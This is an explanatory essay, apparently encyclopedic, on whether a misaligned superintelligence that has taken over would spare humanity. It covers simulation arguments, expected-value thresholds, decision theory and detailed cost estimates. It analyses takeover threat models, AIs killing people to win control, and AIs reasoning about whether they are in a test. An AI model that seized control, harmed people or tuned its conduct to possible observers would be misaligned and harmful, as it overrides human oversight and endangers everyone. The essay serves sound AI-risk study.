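# Whether a superintelligence would respect humanity because of simulation or heat-death considerations

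## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most work on the risks of building one concerns how to stop it taking control of the world from its makers. A smaller literature, which developed largely on internet forums, is about what would happen to people after such a takeover. Its central question is whether an AI that does not care about humans would still have a reason to leave them alive.

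Several writers think a superintelligence might respect humanity because letting humans live would serve its own goals. Their arguments don't depend on the AI being kind. Some suggest that the AI could be living in a computer simulation, and that whoever runs it might reward the AI for leaving humans unharmed. A more powerful agent elsewhere might also be watching, or might one day learn how the AI behaved. Other writers base their arguments on the prospect that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

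### Why the AI starts out indifferent

The arguments concern a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted and don't include caring about humans for their own sake. A goal here is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about, and having one doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. The resulting machine turns first the whole Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *paperclip maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, had in mind an AI whose makers gave it a different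 goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to a human. Many readers instead took the example as a story about a careless instruction.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the assumption behind the example, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. One objection is that such a capable mind would also discover what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man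 may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around that preference.

The thesis is about which minds are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. Neither version settles which goals an AI would acquire in training. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Miller quotes at length in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist but doubts that anyone would get one without trying. He thinks high intelligence is rarely found with such a goal unless someone has worked to combine them. Miller is not much comforted, because a paperclip maximiser would have no interest in torturing anyone, while a machine with a more human-like mind might.

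Others expect something short of complete indifference. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, though his figure combines the AI's own preferences with compensation from outside parties. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, think that a faint preference would do people little good because the AI's other preferences would distort it. They suggest that the AI might preserve a version of humanity edited to its taste, much as people who love nature might still want to get rid of mosquitoes. This dispute is unresolved, but assuming indifference makes it possible to set it aside and consider what outside incentives could do by themselves.

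An AI's indifference to humans matters more if it has a use for the things they depend on, and Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why it would. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Mature technology could turn matter and energy to nearly any purpose and would make it much easier to get more of them. After one successful launch of a self-replicating probe, its descendants could settle a large part of the observable universe. Bostrom notes that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would gain from this, because it could use the surplus to build defences and compute better plans for the territory it cared about.

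In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that the AI could burn the biosphere for energy, and that enclosing the sun in energy collectors would freeze the Earth, whether or not the AI had any use for what lives there. He adds that a species that has built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival. He also quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Greenblatt is more hopeful overall, but agrees that an AI with effectively all power, no care for humans and no outside incentive to spare them would cause everyone's death, probably as a by-product of industrial growth.

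### What "respect" could mean

People who hope that a superintelligence would respect humanity may have quite different outcomes in mind. These outcomes differ in how much the AI would have to give up and how much humans would benefit.

At a minimum, a superintelligence could respect humans by not killing them, though it could do even this to different degrees. Greenblatt points out that an AI could boil the oceans while keeping humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers, and that either would require it to give up less than preserving the Earth would. For these arguments, sparing humanity means leaving humans alive on Earth after an AI has taken control, whether or not they keep any power.

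A more generous AI would also leave people a share of the resources beyond Earth, perhaps a few stars. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humanity ended up with a millionth or a billionth of the universe, since people could have filled the rest with worthwhile lives. An obedient AI, by contrast, would do as people told it and hand back control if they asked. Finally, an AI might value humans for their own sake, in which case it would need no further reason to keep them. Soares compares this to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, but which are still kept because some people like having them around.

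Arguments from simulations and powerful onlookers are meant to secure human survival, sometimes with a modest share of resources. They are seldom meant to secure obedience, and none of them would make the AI care about people. They give it an instrumental reason to spare humans, which is that doing so serves some other goal, such as making more paperclips. Bostrom warned against relying on reasons of this kind for safety. An AI that wants to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with humans as long as that got it the most decimals, but it would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more by destroying them. Similarly, an AI that spared humans in the hope of an outside reward would have reason to do so only as long as it thought somebody might reward it, unless it had bound itself in the meantime.

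### Uncertain rewards and two kinds of goal

An AI that takes simulators into account cannot directly observe whether they exist, so its decisions depend heavily on how it handles uncertainty. Its credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the AI's credence that the act would lead to that outcome. A one-in-five chance of ten planets has an expected value of two planets, so an agent that cares only about the expected number of planets would prefer it to one planet for certain.

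Whether planets are the right thing to count depends on the goal. A goal is linear if twice the resources are worth twice as much. The paperclip maximiser's goal is linear because ten planets make ten times as many paperclips as one. A goal is bounded if the agent can fully or almost fully meet it, after which more resources add little. An AI that needs one planet's worth of material to finish its task gains nothing more from ten. It would turn the gamble down, because the certain planet guarantees success and the gamble gives it one chance in five. Once it controlled a whole solar system, the same AI could give up a planet and lose almost nothing.

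Bostrom argues that even an AI with a bounded goal can have a motive to take everything. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can do so easily, but it can never be entirely certain that it has made 32 and that each meets the specification. More resources would let it check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI has no reason to stop if checking sacrifices nothing it values. This motive is weak, though, and a small reward might outweigh it.

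### Causal and logical decision theory

Expected value also depends on which outcomes an agent treats as following from its choice. Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act with the best effects. Logical decision theory is a family of rules under which the agent chooses as if its decision determined the output of every copy or prediction of its reasoning.

The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, shows the difference. Suppose two AIs that cannot communicate play it once, with planets as the prize. If both cooperate, each gets three planets. If both defect, each gets one. If only one defects, it gets five and the other gets none.

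A causal reasoner treats the other player's choice as something it cannot affect. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 planets instead of 3, and if the other player defects, defecting yields 1 instead of 0. So it defects, an identical AI on the other side does the same, and each gets 1 planet. A logical reasoner that knows it faces an exact copy of itself sees only two possible results, 3 planets each or 1 planet each, so it cooperates. Cooperating can still be the better choice when the copy is imperfect. If the other player predicts the reasoner's choice and matches it with probability p, cooperating yields 3p planets on average and defecting yields p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating therefore yields more on average when p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

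None of this makes a logical reasoner friendly. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares imagines such an AI playing against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock's move does not depend on what the AI will do, so the AI defects and collects its 5 planets. Soares argues that people who release an AI without being able to tell whether it would keep a bargain are probably in much the same position as the rock.

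Some arguments for sparing humanity depend more than others on which decision theory an AI uses. If an AI lives in a simulation whose operators will reward it for good behaviour, its behaviour causes the reward, so a causal reasoner has as much reason to behave well as a logical one. Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of the other. A causal reasoner in base reality (the physical world, not a computer simulation) has no reason to do its part in such a trade, because nothing it does there affects what the other party does. This is why Greenblatt mentions simulations as a way of trading with AIs that are naive about decision theory, under the heading of anthropic capture, Bostrom's name for an AI behaving as it thinks possible simulators would reward.

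### The common form of the arguments

Bostrom's own case for unlimited resource acquisition leaves room for an exception. In a footnote, he allows that a superintelligence might assign a significant probability to living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and that this could give it new instrumental reasons, depending on what kind of simulation it thought most likely. Arguments that build on this opening, and the related ones about stronger agents elsewhere, share four premises:

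1. Some powerful party may exist, such as simulators or a stronger agent elsewhere.
2. That party wants humans spared.
3. It can pay or punish the AI in a currency that the AI cares about.
4. The expected payment outweighs the cost of sparing.

The argument needs all four. If the simulators are only curious to see what an AI does with its freedom, they give it no reason to spare anyone. Offering gratitude to a paperclip maximiser also gives it no reason, because it values only paperclips.

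For simulations, the premises amount to a comparison of expected values. Let s be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation that rewards sparing humanity, and R the reward. Let t be its credence that it is in a simulation that rewards the opposite, and Q that reward. Let W be everything the AI could take in base reality, and c the part of W it would lose by sparing humanity.

| The AI's world | Credence | Value if it spares humanity | Value if it does not |
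|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation that rewards sparing | s | R | 0 |
| Simulation that rewards the opposite | t | 0 | Q |
| Base reality | 1 − s − t | W − c | W |

The table gives simulated matter no value, as suits an AI that wants real paperclips. It also counts simulations that reward neither choice as base reality, which slightly overstates the expected cost of sparing. Multiplying each value by its credence and comparing the two columns, W cancels out, and the AI does better by sparing humanity if

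s × R > (1 − s − t) × c + t × Q.

The left side is what the AI expects to gain from simulators who want humans spared. The right side contains the expected loss in base reality and the expected reward the AI forgoes from simulators who want the opposite. R can also cover punishment if it stands for the difference between how the simulators would treat an AI that spares humans and how they would treat one that does not.

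If the AI's goal is linear, R is 10 planets, c is 1 planet and t is zero, the condition becomes 10s > 1 − s. Sparing humanity is then the better choice when s exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. These values of R and c come from *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), which proposes that a successful human civilisation reward simulated AIs in this way. An AI with a credence of 5 per cent would expect to gain half a planet and lose 0.95 of one by sparing humanity, so it would not do so. At 20 per cent, it would expect to gain 2 planets and lose 0.8, so it would spare humanity.

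As long as t is zero, the threshold for s is c/(R + c). If the reward R is a million times the cost c, the threshold is about one in a million, so a large enough promised reward could seem to settle the matter at almost any credence.

The term t × Q can prevent this. Suppose s is still 20 per cent and the opposite kind of simulator also offers 10 planets. If t is 10 per cent, the AI compares 2 planets with 1.7 and still spares humanity. If t is 15 per cent, it compares 2 with 2.15 and does not, even though it thinks a reward for sparing humanity is more likely than a reward for the opposite. With t still at 15 per cent, raising both rewards to 20 planets would lead the AI to spare humanity again, since it would compare 4 planets with 3.65. But raising R and Q together only makes c matter less, and when both are very large, the decision depends almost entirely on which kind of simulator offers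 more in expectation. If t were 25 per cent and the two kinds of simulator always offered the same reward, no reward would be large enough to make the AI spare humanity.

The same inequality applies to a stronger agent elsewhere, with s as the credence that such an agent exists and would reward the AI for sparing humanity. Heat death is the far-future state in which no usable energy remains to do work or compute. Arguments from heat death fit the inequality only in part, because they involve no party that could reward or punish the AI. They are relevant only to c, which is how much an AI with finite energy and time would lose by leaving the Earth alone.

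## What sparing humanity would cost a superintelligence

The smaller the cost c is, the less an AI needs to expect in return, from simulators or anyone else, for sparing humanity to be its better choice. Writers who have estimated c mostly put it at a minute fraction of what a superintelligence could eventually own. They disagree about how reassuring this is, because an AI that cares nothing for humans has no reason to give up even that much unless it gets something in return.

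### The sunlight that reaches Earth

Suppose the AI encloses the Sun in energy collectors but leaves a gap so that light still falls on Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc about 6,400 kilometres in radius, 150 million kilometres away. The AI would lose the share of the Sun's output that falls on this disc, which is the disc's area divided by the area of a sphere 150 million kilometres in radius, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

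Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things costing $77 each, he could buy only about two billion of them, far fewer than the number available.

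Trade would protect humans' share of sunlight only if they could use it to make something a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this result assumes both countries go on existing, whereas an AI could take the sunlight and use it itself.

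The essay's argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because a company whose AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. Even an AI that preferred to minimize effort might find that the easiest option was to build a successor without that preference. This forecast about what companies will build and how such systems will develop is less certain than the arithmetic.

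If Yudkowsky is right, c is above zero, which is enough for a wholly indifferent AI not to spare humanity. By his own figures, though, c could be very small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more, but still only a fraction of the sunlight that now falls on Earth.

A gap in the collectors would not protect humanity if the AI took the Sun apart. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and *On Eating the Sun* treats that mass as material for computers, whose theoretical top speed rises with the energy they contain. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as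 energy. To spare humanity, an AI with such plans would have to give up the entire Sun or keep people alive under artificial light.

Giving up even the entire Sun would be a trivial loss to an AI that can leave the solar system. Ord puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the combined output of all the galaxies a civilisation could ever affect at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, so the Sun provides one part in 10²⁰ of that total. The sunlight reaching Earth is about five parts in 10³⁰.

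### The cost of delay

The AI would lose much more from delay. Earth would probably be its first industrial base, and building there as fast as possible would make the planet uninhabitable for humans. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks this construction is more likely than solar collectors around the Sun to kill humanity. An AI that built more slowly to keep Earth habitable would launch its first probes later, and some galaxies would move out of reach during the delay.

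Galaxies are moving out of reach because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Ord calculates that a light signal sent today will never reach anything more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Astronomers often express this boundary as a redshift, the degree to which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an article for an astrophysics encyclopedia, puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does, and adds that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. About 20 billion galaxies remain inside. The reachable universe is the matter that probes from Earth could get to before expansion carries it away. For probes travelling at nearly the speed of light, it includes almost all of these galaxies.

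The radius of this region shrinks by about one light-year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the proportion lost in a year is three times 1/16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the total, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. Halving a probe's speed cuts the volume it can reach to an eighth, but a year's delay still loses about the same proportion of that volume. Ord warns that all of this depends on the standard model of cosmology, and that the limits might not apply if the universe's expansion stops accelerating.

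At this rate, giving up the whole Sun costs an AI about as much as waiting two thousandths of a second.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by something "more like a month than a year". In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt also thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. A month's delay would reduce what the AI could eventually obtain by about one part in 60 billion. Neither writer models the industrial growth that would determine the length of the delay, so that length is much less certain than the loss per year.

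Delay should count as a loss from sparing humanity only if it exceeds what the AI would choose anyway. Matolcsi points out that a careful AI might want time to make sure its probes and successors would keep its goals before sending them beyond its control. It could also build its industry on Mars. Ord makes a related point about human expansion: waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion.

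Competition from other civilisations could increase the loss from delay, because an AI that started late would lose territory to them as well as to cosmic expansion. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light-years away, since Earth would otherwise have been colonised already. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of its territory. That bound seems slightly too low. If rivals on every side set out at the same time as the AI and met it halfway, it would hold a sphere about 50 million light-years in radius. A year's delay would move the border inwards by half a light-year, reducing the sphere's volume by about three parts in a hundred million. If the rivals had a head start, the AI's sphere would be smaller and a year's delay would reduce it by a larger proportion.

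*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) examines how such civilisations would limit each other. If a newcomer can already see another civilisation's territory when it sets out, a higher speed limit for everyone helps the newcomer only up to a point. Beyond that point, the other civilisation's head start outweighs the newcomer's extra reach.

An AI could lose far more by delaying if it has rivals on Earth. If several AIs are racing to expand and can't agree to slow down, one that pauses for the sake of humans may lose a large share of everything to the others. Christiano notes that going a couple of days faster benefits AIs as a group very little but may benefit one of them a great deal. The estimate of one part in 5 billion a year therefore applies to an AI that has already won, or to a group of AIs that can keep an agreement.

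It also assumes a patient AI. An AI that valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08 per cent of that value from a month's delay, about fifty million times what it would lose from galaxies receding out of reach in that time. Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI might not protect people if it had only a small motive to do so, though he thinks such an AI would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal with humans.

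### Burning the biosphere and guarding the survivors

Soares's other two reasons for expecting an AI to kill everyone, the energy in the biosphere and the danger of a rival AI, also add to c. He argues that an AI would harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun if living matter yielded more energy than collecting it took. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day, but says he has not checked this for years.

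The figure of ten days' sunlight is about right for a forest. Sunlight averages roughly 29 megajoules per square metre per day at the top of the atmosphere, so ten days' worth is 290 megajoules, about what 16 kilograms of dry wood releases when burned. Dense forest holds that much, but grassland, desert and open ocean hold far less, so ten days is too high as an average for the planet. The error hardly matters to the total, because even at ten days' worth everywhere, the biosphere would contain less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second.

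Burning the biosphere for energy would help the AI most at the start, before it had built collectors in space. If the AI was already using all the sunlight that reaches Earth, the biosphere would give it another ten days' worth of energy. If that let it launch ten days sooner, it would gain about five parts in a trillion of the reachable universe. An AI with a smaller energy supply might save more time. Christiano nevertheless calls the gain a rounding error compared with what the AI would give up to keep the planet habitable.

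The AI would have to watch survivors to stop them from building a rival, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them closely enough that no one could evade it. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep the people alive.

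Guarding against humans may well take few resources, but any remaining risk could still mean a large expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to a human-built rival would be as bad for the AI, in expectation, as 5,000 years of delay. c therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the AI can shut down human computing. It could destroy every chip factory and still count as having spared humanity. Christiano's estimate seems reasonable once the AI has complete control, but the danger from humans could be much greater before then.

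### Deaths during a takeover

Before an AI has won, however, showing restraint may reduce its chance of winning. Suppose that killing a large number of people would raise that chance by one percentage point. By holding back, the AI would then lose, on average, 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, which is fifty million times what it would lose from a year's delay. Many people could therefore die before the AI wins, no matter how little it would lose by keeping the rest alive afterwards.

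Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He also thinks a relatively weak AI might kill people to carry out threats meant to make them back down, or because it had no other reliable way to make them harmless. Greenblatt also expects more deaths if the AIs that take over are weaker. Failed takeover attempts could kill many people too. But an AI that still needed human allies might do better by killing fewer people.

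Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He counts it as death if an AI scans and uploads people against their will or rewires them into someone very different. To estimate the risk from industrial expansion, he starts with his 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He estimates a 15 per cent chance that such a motive would fail to protect them, after allowing for AIs whose motive is stronger. This gives about a 72 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.85) that a motive exists and is enough. After also allowing for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

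He estimates that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, provided that industrial expansion does not cause extinction, and would carry a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone. He puts the chance of mass deaths because AIs actively want to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition, at 8 per cent, and the chance of extinction for the same reason at 4 per cent.

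Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In the discussion of Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then lowered it to about 20 per cent. The breakdown is more useful than the totals because it shows that a promise of reward for sparing humanity, even one the AI fully believed, might do little to prevent deaths while it is still fighting for control.

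### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Christiano estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. At Ord's rate, that is equivalent to a delay of between two days and five years. With so little at stake, Christiano argues, even a very weak preference about humans would decide whether an AI spared them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He also doubts that most minds have preferences simple enough to exclude any concern for the civilisation that made them. But he acknowledges that a weak preference for humans being dead would be just as decisive.

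Soares replies that his post was only about an AI with no concern for humans. He thinks that making an AI care about humans even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doesn't count an altered humanity as survival. The two therefore agree about what an indifferent AI would do but disagree about how likely an AI is to be indifferent.

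"Slight" can also be misleading when the quantities are so large. A reader replying to Greenblatt imagines an AI that minds killing one person as much as losing a thousandth of a star. It would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, and the reader supposes that it would slow its expansion for them. But Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach, and at his rate of loss, a delay of 13 seconds to 21 minutes would put eight million of them out of reach. This AI would give up the Sun to spare humanity, but it would accept a month's delay only if it valued each person at roughly 2 to 200 stars.

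Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as computer copies might take about a trillionth. He also says that an AI with a slight preference for protecting people might never act on it. He observes that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny, easily met priorities unrelated to their other work, though an AI managing a vast industrial expansion might be better at it.

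### The estimates together

These fractions are for a patient AI that has already secured control. They overlap, so adding them up would count some costs twice.

| What the AI gives up | Fraction of reachable resources | Calculated or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 5 in 10³⁰ | Calculated from Ord's power figures |
| The whole Sun | 1 in 10²⁰ | Calculated from the same figures |
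| One year's delay, with no rival civilisations | 1 in 5 billion | Calculated by Ord |
| One month's delay, with no rival civilisations | 1 in 60 billion | Cost calculated; length of delay guessed |
| One year's delay, with rivals 100 million light-years away | 1 to 3 in 100 million | Calculated from a guessed distance |
| Energy in the biosphere | About 5 in a trillion | Calculated from Soares's rough figure and a guessed saving of ten days |
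| Guarding against a human-built rival AI | Less than 1 in a trillion, plus any remaining risk | Guessed by Christiano |
| Preserving Earth, all costs included | Less than 1 in a billion | Guessed by Greenblatt |

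## How likely an AI should think it is that it is simulated

Before an indifferent AI would spare humanity in the hope of a reward from simulators, it would have to think it might be living in a simulation. Its credence in a simulation that rewards sparing humanity, called s earlier, can't exceed its credence that it is in a simulation at all. Most attempts to estimate that second credence start from an argument that Bostrom published in 2003 under the title *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*

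### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom was writing about people. He considered ancestor simulations, in which a civilisation recreates its own evolutionary history, or a variation on it, with conscious people inside. Only a "posthuman" civilisation, with far better technology than ours, could run them. Bostrom did not conclude that we live in such a simulation, only that at least one of these claims is true:

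1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches the posthuman stage.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, and let N be the average number of ancestor simulations that each posthuman civilisation runs. There are then fN simulated histories for every real one. If all the histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is fN/(fN + 1).

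Suppose 1 per cent of civilisations survive to maturity (f = 0.01) and each of those runs 1,000 simulations (N = 1,000). For every 100 real histories there are then 1,000 simulated ones, so 10/11 of all histories, or about 91 per cent, are simulated. This fraction is small only if fN is small, which means that few civilisations mature or that the mature ones run few simulations. Those are the first two claims, and if both are false, the third follows.

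The share of people who are in simulations depends on the assumption about population. If the 99 civilisations that died out had each held a thousand times as many people as the survivor, and the simulations copied the survivor, only about 1 per cent of people would be in simulations. This is less of a problem for an AI asking the same question about itself, because it can count takeovers instead of people, and a history with a takeover usually contains only one.

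Bostrom uses an indifference principle to convert a fraction into a credence. If a certain fraction of the people with experiences like yours are in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should equal that fraction. Nobody knows f or N, so in practice people spread their credence over all three claims. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Harris reports that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20 per cent, and that the philosopher David Chalmers has put it at roughly 25 per cent.

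### Why an AI might have more reason to suspect it

Bostrom's argument works only if a simulated person can be conscious, which some philosophers doubt. An AI can worry that it is simulated without settling that question, because it is already a program and anyone with a copy can run it in a fake world. The people in that world don't have to be conscious, as long as the AI can't tell that they aren't.

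AI developers also routinely put their systems in artificial settings to see how they behave, so an AI knows that many of the situations it meets are tests. *A neglected alignment strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that any civilisation able to release a superintelligence would rationally run extensive simulations first to check that it was safe, and that the AI therefore could not know whether its release was real. This claim seems too strong, because a civilisation that loses control of its first superintelligence probably did not test it very well, and would need remarkable technology to simulate a whole world convincingly enough to fool a superintelligence.

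Civilisations that have already built a superintelligence safely are more likely to run such simulations. They would have the technology, and an AI takeover is one of the moments in history they would most want to study. They might want to know how often such takeovers happen, or what the AIs do afterwards. Under Matolcsi's proposal, they would also have reason to use the simulations to reward AIs that behave well.

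Suppose half of all civilisations lose control of their AI, and each of the others later runs two simulations of an AI takeover. For every two civilisations, there is then one real takeover and two simulated ones. An AI that has just taken over is in one of these three, so it should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation.

For the same numbers, f = 1/2 and N = 2, Bostrom's formula fN/(fN + 1) gives a different answer, 1/2, because it also counts the real history in which the makers kept control. An AI that has just taken over from its makers knows it isn't in that history. Leaving it out changes the formula to fN/(fN + 1 − f), which gives 2/3.

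The result depends heavily on how many civilisations succeed and how many simulations each one runs. If only 1 per cent succeed and each still runs two simulations, the AI's credence falls to about 2 per cent. If each runs a thousand, it rises to 91 per cent. In the earlier example of a reward of ten planets for giving up one, the AI needed a credence above 9 per cent. If each successful civilisation ran two simulations and every simulation offered that reward, the AI would reach this figure only if more than about 5 per cent of civilisations succeeded, and it cannot observe how many do.

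### Problems with the indifference principle

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that an agent with particular information about its own case should use that information rather than general proportions. Bostrom can reply that he asks for indifference only when someone has no such information, but it is hard to tell when someone has none.

If ten people wake in identical white rooms and know only that nine of them are simulated, it seems each should be 90 per cent confident of being simulated. But if they also know that all nine simulated people are squid-like creatures with tentacles, a person who sees that she has human arms can be confident that she is the real one.

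Our own position can look like hers. Historians in the far future won't know exactly which books are on your shelves, so no one in their ancestor simulations will see that exact row. Since you do see it, you might conclude that you are real. A newly powerful AI could reason the same way from the names of the engineers who built it.

A trivial detail shouldn't prove that the world is real, so this reasoning contains a mistake. One way to find it is to ask what the AI should have expected before it observed anything. Suppose a world has one real takeover and nine simulated ones, and exactly one of the ten AIs was built by engineers with those names. The names are no more likely to appear in the real takeover than in any particular simulation, so there are ten equally likely arrangements, and in nine of them the AI with those engineers is simulated. Seeing the names doesn't help the AI tell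 which arrangement it is in. If it assigns a 5 per cent probability to being the real AI in a world with nine simulated ones, it must assign at least 45 per cent to being one of the nine.

The same reasoning weakens the squid case, provided the simulated creatures don't know they are simulated. Suppose humans plan to simulate only squid-people, who will wrongly believe that they are real and that they will one day run simulations. Before considering any evidence, we would have little reason to think this more likely than a world in which some other species simulates humans who wrongly believe that they will one day simulate squid-people.

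Under this version of the argument, an AI should not believe both that simulations like its own world vastly outnumber the real thing and that it is probably real. But the argument does not establish how many simulations there are, so the AI can still believe it is probably real if it gives up the first belief. Whether it should do that depends on how likely it thought a world full of simulations was to begin with, and there is no agreed way to set such starting probabilities.

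Treating similar-looking possibilities as equally likely can give different answers depending on how someone describes them. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to a metre, and every side length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is one half. A cube with a half-metre side has a volume of an eighth of a cubic metre, so if every volume is equally likely instead, the chance of getting one of those same cubes is one eighth. Very large numbers cause trouble too. Even if all the evidence indicated that nobody would ever run a simulation, someone could imagine a civilisation that simulates trillions of worlds containing exactly that evidence, and the number of copies might outweigh everything the AI had observed. It seems reasonable for an AI to distrust an argument that no evidence could count against.

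An AI would estimate f and N partly from what it knows about physics and computing, but if it is in a simulation, that knowledge may not apply to the simulators' world.

### Whether civilisations would run the simulations

Harris accepts that if most civilisations matured and ran many simulations, we would probably be in one. But he argues that N is likely to be small because running simulations is dangerous for the people who run them.

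In his argument, base reality is level 0, a simulation that runs there is level 1, a simulation that people at level 1 create is level 2, and so on. Every level ultimately depends on computers in base reality, which have limited capacity. If every civilisation that can run simulations does so, one will eventually start a simulation that the computers cannot support, and everyone inside the overloaded simulation might cease to exist. Simulators closer to base reality may also foresee this and shut down any world whose inhabitants begin to make simulations. A civilisation that isn't sure it is real therefore has a strong selfish reason not to run simulations.

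One objection is that people are often reckless about their own survival, as with nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris answers that those are largely collective action problems, in which each country gains by behaving badly. But a civilisation that refrains from running simulations reduces its own risk whatever others do. He also thinks that a civilisation that survives long enough to run such simulations has probably learned to take this kind of risk seriously.

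The risk seems smaller for simulations of AI takeovers. Harris considers simulations of whole histories, whose conscious inhabitants may go on to build simulations of their own. Someone who wants to know how an AI treats its makers can stop the simulation soon after finding out, before the AI has built much. Harris's argument gives an AI some reason to lower its estimate of N, but it gives the AI more reason to doubt that it is in a full ancestor simulation than to doubt that it is in a short test.

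### Counting copies or weighing them

So far, every copy has counted the same. Some writers would instead weight each copy by its "measure", meaning how much of reality it makes up. An AI that accepted this could agree that simulated AIs outnumber real ones and still conclude that it was probably real.

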